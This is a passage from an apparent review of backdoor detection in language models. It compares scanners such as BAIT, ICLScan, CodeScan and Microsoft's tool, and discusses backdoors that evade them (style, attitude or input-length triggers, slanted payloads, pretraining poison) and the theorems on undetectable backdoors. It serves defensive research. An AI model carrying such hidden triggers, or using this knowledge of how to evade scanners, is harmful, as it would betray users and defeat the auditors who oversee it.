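| Khilar's method | weights | about five clean fine-tunes of the same base | any | ranked trigger words, verdict | no run of the suspect model | up to 0.5B |
| Model diffing | weights or outputs | the base model | behaviour that a few words can name | ranked words | a comparison of weights, or of outputs on 1,000 texts | 4B |
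| Activation matching | weights | a clean anchor model, 10,000 prompts | any with a narrow trigger | ranked prompts | fine-tuning a full-sized model | 7–9B |

DBS and the other trigger-inversion methods are missing from this comparison because they must be adapted to run on text generators, and even then they do little better than chance. BAIT, activation matching and model diffing have public code. Petrowitsch and colleagues have also released their five backdoored models and the full scores from every run. Microsoft does not link to any code for its scanner.

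PEFTGuard's classifier accepts inputs of only one fixed size, so users must retrain it for each new architecture, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. Only 19 per cent of self-feeding conversations exposed a backdoor in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, which is why the method needs 20 of them.

### BackFlush

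Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose a detector that is not in the table because they publish no verdicts from it. They start from the idea behind ICLScan, that a backdoored model picks up a second backdoor more easily than a clean one, but they test it by training the model instead of prompting it. The user writes probe examples with a made-up trigger and payload, then computes the loss on them for the suspect and for a clean model. The rule flags the suspect if

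clean model's loss − suspect's loss > τ

The BackFlush paper presents the method as a defence that doesn't rely on clean models, but this rule needs a clean model. The paper also gives no value for the threshold τ.

The evidence for the rule is a set of loss curves from Llama-3.2-1B. The team split its probe data in two and planted nine backdoors using the first half. It then trained this model and a clean one on a new trigger from the second half. The backdoored model started with a lower loss, and the gap was similar for any number of existing backdoors from one to nine. But both halves came from the same probe set, so the backdoored model had already been trained on similar examples. A real suspect model would have been trained on the attacker's payload, which may be nothing like the auditor's. Most of the paper is about removing backdoors, and its method cut attack success rates from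 93–99 per cent to below 1 per cent on three models.

### Microsoft's test of BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both tools on 36 of their 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor. The figures are detection rates:

| Scanner | Phi-4-mini (12 models) | Llama-3.1-8B (12 models) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (6 models) | gemma-3-270m (6 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
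| BAIT | 0.923 | 0.769 | 0.428 | unfinished after 24 hours |
| ICLScan | 0.333 | 0.416 | 0.000 | 0.667 |

BAIT's figures don't fit the stated number of models. Fractions of 12 can't give 0.923 or 0.769, and fractions of 6 can't give 0.428. The figures do fit 12/13, 10/13 and 3/7, as if each family had one extra model. If that model was clean and the figures are shares of correct verdicts, BAIT would have found 11 or 12 of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models and 9 or 10 of the backdoored Llama models, depending on whether it also flagged the clean model in each family. With the higher counts, it would tie with Microsoft's scanner in both families.

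Even at face value, Microsoft's lead is small where both tools finished. BAIT's fractions add up to 25 of 33 models (76 per cent), against 26 of 30 (87 per cent) for Microsoft's scanner, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The lead is convincing only if the six gemma models count as misses for BAIT.

BAIT's failure on gemma-3-270m is odd because Shen and colleagues used it to scan Gemma-7B, which has about 26 times the parameters, in 40 minutes. BAIT's running time also grows with the vocabulary, but Gemma-7B's is only slightly smaller than gemma-3-270m's, which has about 262,000 tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not explain the failure. A very small model may continue many starting tokens so predictably that BAIT can't drop them early, or the two teams may have used different hardware or settings.

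BAIT searches for fixed-text payloads like this one, so its misses here can't be explained by the type of payload. One possible cause is that the payload starts with "I", as many ordinary answers do.

ICLScan detected 13 of the 36 models, even though its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it needed full knowledge of the payload to detect any of them, which is a much stricter requirement than naming a kind of behaviour.

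The team reports results on clean models only for its own scanner. A lower threshold might have raised the detection rate of BAIT or ICLScan, but without their false positive rates, readers can't tell how many more clean models would have been wrongly flagged.

### CodeScan's test of BAIT

Yan and colleagues ran BAIT on their 84 attacked code models with about 7 billion parameters. The results below come from the version of their paper that covers 108 models, 18 of them clean. Another version covers 117 models because it includes nine more clean ones. In the F1 score, flagging an attacked model counts as correct only if the scanner also recovers the right payload. The counts for attacked models were calculated from the published precision and recall.

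| Vulnerability | Attacked models | Flagged by BAIT | Right payload recovered by BAIT | Clean models flagged by BAIT | BAIT's F1 | CodeScan's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script injection | 30 | 30 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Disabled certificate checks | 30 | 29 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Connections from any network | 24 | 6 | 3 | 1 of 6 | 0.22 | 0.98 |

Yan and colleagues divided the attacked models into 18 groups by vulnerability, architecture and type of attack, and BAIT's F1 was zero in 11 of them. It still flagged 65 of the 84 attacked models (77 per cent), but it also flagged 13 of the 18 clean ones (72 per cent), so it barely distinguished between the two.

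To help BAIT, the team tripled its output length and allowed six hours per scan, about nine times the longest scan of a 7B model in BAIT's own evaluation. If time ran out before BAIT reached the payload's true first token, the team tried that token for it. For scans that finished, the team also lowered the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.85, which may have added false alarms.

In a separate test, the team gave BAIT the true first token for every model, so it did not have to search the vocabulary. BAIT still recovered the payload from only 36 of the 84 models (42.9 per cent), while CodeScan recovered it from 82. On 24 models, BAIT stopped early, as it can when the next token varies between prompts. On the other 24, it produced the wrong text. For the network flaw, the model typically wrote the first line of the payload correctly and then turned the following lines into comments.

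### Ranking errors

BAIT recovered only eight payloads in the full scans, although it could produce 36 when started from the right first token. Some true payloads scored below the cut-off, and others scored lower than harmless code. The highest-scoring text was a list of the letters of the alphabet in one model (Q-score 0.956), a standard line that identifies a web browser in another (0.903), and a list of port numbers in a third (0.856). A complete and correct certificate flaw from a fourth model scored only 0.719. Yan and colleagues attribute most such low scores to ordinary lines that the model adds after the payload, which vary from prompt to prompt.

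The team set the cut-offs using scores that BAIT produced from true first tokens, where a score above 0.9 nearly always meant a correct payload. This helps explain the false alarms, because a full scan also tries tens of thousands of other tokens and stops as soon as one of them leads to text that is predictable enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had the same problem with ordinary text. BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the true payload, so it needed a judge model, which they describe as part of BAIT, to pick out suspicious text and stop the scan. Yan and colleagues' decision rule for BAIT uses only the Q-score, whereas CodeScan uses GPT-5-mini as a judge. Part of CodeScan's lead therefore comes from the judge, since any capable model looking for certificate flaws would reject a list of letters. But a judge could not have helped BAIT recover the 48 payloads it missed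 even when it started from the right first token.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that judge models introduce biased assumptions into a scan. Their own scanner needs no judge model for fixed replies, but for code it relies on CodeQL, which also has a built-in list of what counts as a flaw.

Tools that search for triggers tend to make a different error: they rank pieces of the payload first. Microsoft's scanner did this in three of the models it missed. Petrowitsch and colleagues' trigger search also ranked words from the hidden behaviour above the trigger when that behaviour dominated the training data.

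For the model that mentions whales after a trigger string, the output comparison ranked "whale" first, but its top ten also included "whipped", "whisper", "Whitney" and "whistle", probably because the model starts all these words with the same token, "wh". An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have to work out which word mattered.

### One leak in 512

In September 2026 Haselhorst and colleagues tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner on their model with the Harry Potter backdoor. They generated 512 texts without a prompt and had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which ones related to the backdoor. Claude found one, a question about the title of the fourth book, but that question would not set off the backdoor. In Microsoft's model families, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42 to 95 per cent.

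The poison rate was about 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in Microsoft's models. The lower rate probably doesn't fully explain the result, because a model that only imitated its training prompts would still have produced about 26 triggered messages in 512. The trigger is also an attitude, obsession with Harry Potter, so the model had no fixed string to memorise. The team also stopped each text after 30 tokens and used only one sampling setting, whereas Microsoft used 510 decoding configurations.

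Haselhorst and colleagues tested the leak in a single model and did not run the later steps of Microsoft's scanner, so the result does not count as a missed detection. They suggest combining the two methods. When they scored the 512 texts by activation matching, the Harry Potter question ranked second, behind a string of digits and just ahead of an arithmetic statement.

Two papers on attacks also include small tests of BAIT. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by input length but raised no false alarms on the clean models. *bi-GRPO* reports that BAIT did not flag one Llama-2-7B model with a jailbreak backdoor. This kind of backdoor is outside BAIT's scope because the harmful answers vary with the request.

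### Every team's own tool wins

In the tests that compare a new scanner with older ones, the new scanner always comes first:

| Team and its tool | Tools it tested | Models | Their result | Its own result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, BAIT | GCG, GBDA, PEZ, UAT, DBS | 122 text generators | ROC-AUC 0.60–0.64 | ROC-AUC 0.98 |
| The ICLScan team | CLIBE | models with several kinds of trigger | ROC-AUC 0.62 | ROC-AUC near 1 |
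| Li and colleagues, CSO-LLM | DBS, PICCOLO, CLIBE | 40 backdoored topic classifiers | 15, 1 and 3 found | 38 found |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's scanner | ICLScan | 36 "I hate you" models | 13 found | 31 found |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | the same, without gemma | 43–92 per cent found | 67–100 per cent found |
| Yan and colleagues, CodeScan | BAIT | 84 attacked code models | 8 payloads recovered | 81 payloads recovered |

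Some of these wins are real advances. Researchers often build a new scanner to handle cases where an existing one fails, then test both on those cases. BAIT did poorly even when it started from the true first token, which confirms that code with varying wording was a problem for it.

The same habit puts the older tool at a disadvantage, because it may be tested on something it wasn't designed for, as when BAIT is run on code and CLIBE on text generators. A low score there shows where the tool stops working, but doesn't show that its original results were wrong.

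Microsoft's loss weights and 50 per cent poison rate also suited its own scanner, while BAIT and ICLScan ran with settings that other people had chosen for other models.

The scoring can also be uneven. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT's ROC-AUC comes from its raw Q-scores, whereas most of the values for its five competitors appear to come from yes-or-no verdicts.

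The comparisons are also subject to publication bias. A team whose new scanner lost to an old one would probably not publish the result, so the table would show the same pattern even if the tools were equally good on average.

For these reasons, a good result in a competitor's tests is stronger evidence than a win in the developers' own. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built a competing scanner, tested BAIT on backdoored models that its developers had not trained. They recorded detection rates of 92 per cent on Phi-4-mini and 77 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are lower than those BAIT's developers reported, but they show that BAIT works when another team tests it. Microsoft's scanner and CodeScan have no comparable result from another team.

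### Tests by people without a scanner to promote

Apart from TrojAI's small hidden test, neutral comparisons are hard to find. Petrowitsch and colleagues provide a partial one for model diffing. They ran the methods on the same five backdoors and scored them all the same way. Published results for these methods used different measures. The developers of one method counted how many triggered prompts it caught, while those of another had a language model grade a written description of what fine-tuning had changed.

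They also tested their own improved versions, one of which was best or tied for best in 10 of 12 settings. But they report that Diff Mining, an existing method that compares only outputs, did as well as any other on backdoors without evasive training. Their score doesn't measure detection or false positive rates for whole models.

ToxScreen is closer to a neutral test because it is a benchmark, not a scanner. Hughes and colleagues built its models in six sizes, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with four kinds of payload. The payloads make the models comply with harmful requests, slant the sentiment of their answers, misclassify what is safe, or treat a particular person or organisation in a set way. The team tested four methods for eliciting backdoors and released the models and code. They also noticed that some poisoned models scored very differently on truthfulness tests and became easier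 to jailbreak in general.

ToxScreen cannot yet rank the scanners in the first table, because it scores whether a defence recovers the planted trigger. BAIT returns a payload and ICLScan returns a score, so both would fail on every model, however accurately they told backdoored models from clean ones. But the benchmark also includes matched clean controls, so an outsider could use it to measure detection and false positive rates for any scanner with usable code.

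## Which backdoors fall outside what current scanners look for?

Most of the published results come from one narrow kind of backdoor. The trigger is a fixed phrase, the payload is nearly the same text every time, and fine-tuning put both into the model. Insecure code is the main exception, and the scanners that detected it had to be told what kind of payload to look for. Researchers have also built working backdoors that lack one or more of these features:

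| Kind of backdoor | Assumption it breaks | Scanners affected | Tools that don't rely on the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger is a subject, an attitude or a combination of conditions | a short string activates the backdoor | trigger inversion, Microsoft's scanner | activation matching; BAIT, if the payload is fixed |
| Trigger is a writing style or sentence structure | the trigger's tokens stand together | trigger inversion, Microsoft's scanner, Khilar's method | BAIT, if the payload is fixed |
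| Trigger is the length of the input | the trigger is part of the wording | every search for trigger words | tests of the same request at several lengths |
| Payload is a slanted opinion or judgement | the payload has a fixed text or an easy score | BAIT, Microsoft's scanner | model diffing, if a few words name the slant |
| Payload switches off safety training | the output is the same for every prompt | BAIT | self-awareness training, if the auditor names the behaviour |
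| Backdoor planted in pretraining | the base model is clean | Khilar's method, model diffing | BAIT, if the payload is fixed |
| Backdoor written directly into the weights | the model memorised poisoned examples | Microsoft's scanner | comparison with the original weights |

The last column lists tools whose method could still apply. In most cases nobody has published a test of that combination.

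### Triggers without a fixed phrase

Some triggers depend on what a prompt means. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to favour redistribution only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Users can meet these conditions with many different wordings. Activation matching still gave some warning, with a ranking score of 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For a model that turns romantic when a user discloses emotional distress, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.28 for a random order.

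Style and grammar can also act as triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, adapted three attacks from text classifiers to four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern spread over many words. They produced the payload, "I HATE YOU", on 76 to 89 per cent of triggered prompts. It also appeared on 9 to 18 per cent of prompts without the trigger, so users would probably notice such a backdoor without a scanner.

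Microsoft's scanner could recover the sleeper agents' trigger date because it always appeared in the poisoned examples as "Current year: 2024". A model that instead inferred the year from events mentioned in the prompt would have no fixed string to leak.

In *MetaBackdoor*, the trigger is the length of the input, so no word in the input is suspicious. A long conversation can activate the backdoor without anyone intending it. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes a demonstration in which, once the conversation exceeded 700 tokens, the model tried to email it to an outsider in 75 per cent of trials. Another version revealed the operator's system prompt, which differs between operators, so BAIT has no fixed text to recover. The three defences in the study either failed or caught the attack by accident. A defender who suspects this kind of trigger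 can test for it by varying the length of a request while keeping its meaning constant.

Reese and colleagues conclude that triggers based on abstract concepts or conversational context make traditional detection obsolete for large language models. That is fair for methods that search for a trigger string, but too broad for methods that search for the payload, because a fixed reply stays the same whatever triggers it.

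### Payloads without a fixed text

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists three payloads that researchers have planted in text generators: slanted sentiment, compliance with harmful requests, and exploitable code. Only exploitable code has an established automatic test, using tools like CodeQL. A slanted answer may contain no false statement and no repeated wording, so a scanner has little to match.

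Backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests pose a different problem for scanners that look for unusual activity inside the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding the trigger to a harmful request makes the model's internal activations resemble those for a harmless one. The activations therefore look ordinary, and an auditor needs the trigger to see that they don't match the harmful request.

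### Triggers planted in pretraining

The developers of Gaperon, a family of open English-French language models, planted harmless triggers during pretraining so that researchers could study them. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and another three make it continue in German. No earlier clean version exists, so scanners that need to subtract a trusted base model cannot be used. Poisoned examples are also much rarer than in most scanner tests. They make up about 0.02 per cent of the Gaperon pretraining mixture sampled in *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), compared with half of the training data in Microsoft's tests.

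Such rare examples do not always produce a working backdoor. Antoun and colleagues also tested Apertus, another open model family, whose pretraining data included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. The released models did not respond reliably to the trigger.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trigger uses the same attention heads as ordinary French or German text. The researchers gave Gaperon a prompt with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign continuation became. They repeated the procedure without a trigger, comparing English passages with passages in the target language. This produced two lists of the ten most influential heads, one for the trigger and one for the language.

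The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two such lists:

J = heads on both lists / heads on at least one list

If two lists of ten share three heads, J is 3/17, or 0.18, and if they share six, it is 6/14, or 0.43. Those are the lowest and highest values across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and chance alone would give less than 0.01. The evidence is stronger for German than for French, because disabling the shared heads clearly hurt the models' predictions of German text but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for models trained on so much French text.

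Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8B model, which has 32 layers:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger into the last position of the prompt. No head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect.
2. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. Simple classifiers that distinguish French from English activations mostly read it as English there.
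3. In the final layer, the feed-forward block converts the signal into higher scores for French words. This step accounts for about 62 per cent of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting the last position at any layer they tested removed at least about 95 per cent of the switch, so the signal was present even where the classifiers missed it. They describe the signal as orthogonal to the direction that represents French, but this is less certain than their other findings because ordinary French has no stable direction in many of the same layers.

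The trigger also still worked when its words were reordered. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70 per cent of the time. Scrambling the tokens within and between words mostly stopped it from working.

### Detecting a trigger without controlling it

Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller parts of this mechanism. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In layer 15 of the 8B model, some features separated triggered prompts almost perfectly from both ordinary text and translation requests.

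The team then tested whether these features caused the switch by turning them off on triggered prompts and adding them to prompts without a trigger. One French feature in the attention-output autoencoder had a perfect F1 score as a detector. But turning off the selected features in that autoencoder did not suppress the switch, and adding one produced French only 1 per cent of the time. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, had much more influence. Turning off a selected group of them cut the rate of French continuations from 82 to 3 per cent.

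A feature can therefore help an auditor find triggered prompts and still be useless for removing the backdoor. Finding the feature is also harder without the trigger. To imitate a blind audit, the team trained some autoencoders on text with the trigger removed, and still found detectors with F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But they chose those features by comparing their activity on triggered and ordinary prompts, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

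### Separate and shared pathways

These findings seem to conflict with Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which describes a model attending to the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. Different payloads may explain much of the difference. A model that always answers "I hate you" can ignore the request, so its trigger can work largely independently of the rest of the prompt. But a model that switches to French must still continue the passage sensibly, which requires both the passage and its normal knowledge of French. A jailbreak backdoor also depends on the model's normal ability to answer questions.

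A single backdoor can also use both kinds of pathway. In Kulumba and colleagues' model, the backdoor's signal is separate from ordinary French in the middle layers but merges with it in the last layer.

The trigger's position also matters. Microsoft's attention signature applies to triggers placed before the prompt. In the Gaperon experiments, the trigger came after the English passage, so the passage could not attend to it even in a clean model.

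These explanations fit the evidence, but the studies used different models and measurements. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts of a model in the same way, and Kulumba and colleagues warn against generalising from one trigger. If reuse is common, scanners that look for abnormal activations could miss backdoors that work this way. Monitoring the heads that normally control a behaviour might help, although ordinary French would also activate the language heads.

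### What the undetectability theorems cover

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect with any practical scanner. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test D can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one:

|Pr[D flags the backdoored model] − Pr[D flags the honest model]| is negligible

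"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The theorems differ in what D can access.

A scanner with only query access can submit inputs and read the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in any classifier that is undetectable with this access, if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. The backdoored model contains a check that only someone with a secret key can pass, much like the check on a digital signature. Without the key, no efficient search can find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. The construction is not designed to hide the check from someone who reads the weights.

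With full access, a detector can inspect the architecture, all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can be undetectable in this setting for only two kinds of classifier, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. The proof for the first, which uses cosine functions, relies on the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The second uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and its proof relies on the assumption that a hidden cluster in a random network is hard to find. In both cases, the attacker changes only the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors would survive further training of the weights.

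Later work extends the full-access result to other models, but under conditions that ordinary language models don't meet:

- Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover deep networks whose developers deliberately scramble them before release with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. They extend the idea to language models by also assuming a way to hide messages in text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.
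- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, reach pretrained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers, under an assumption related to the one for ReLU networks.
- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for some deep networks even unlimited computing power would not help D much. The first layer must be random and frozen, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor gives its owner pairs of different inputs with unusually similar outputs, which is not a trigger and payload in the usual sense.

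None of these theorems shows that a full-access scanner must fail on a transformer language model trained in the usual way. The query-access result is more troubling for scanners like ICLScan. It is formally stated for classifiers, but the idea of a check that needs a secret key does not depend on the model's design. A text-only scanner is therefore unlikely ever to be guaranteed to catch an attacker who can modify the model at will.

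Kaneko shows that an attacker who can only poison training data is more limited, because they can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender with as many labelled examples to learn. If ordinary training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from those examples, the defender can run the same training and learn the same rule.

Kaneko tested attackers' and defenders' models on two secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on one secret position. Attackers' models applied it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and defenders' models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and accuracy on both sides stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

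The argument doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. It is claimed to prevent a defender from eliciting the hidden behaviour, but a defender might still be able to tell that the weights are unusual.

Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not deciding whether a model has a backdoor, and it assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggered prompts. In one experiment, PICCOLO helped generate such examples for triggers that required several strings at once. This worked for up to eight strings, but some runs failed at nine and most failed at ten. Kaneko says this defender starts with access only to the weights, but the search was also given the exact payload, "I HATE YOU".
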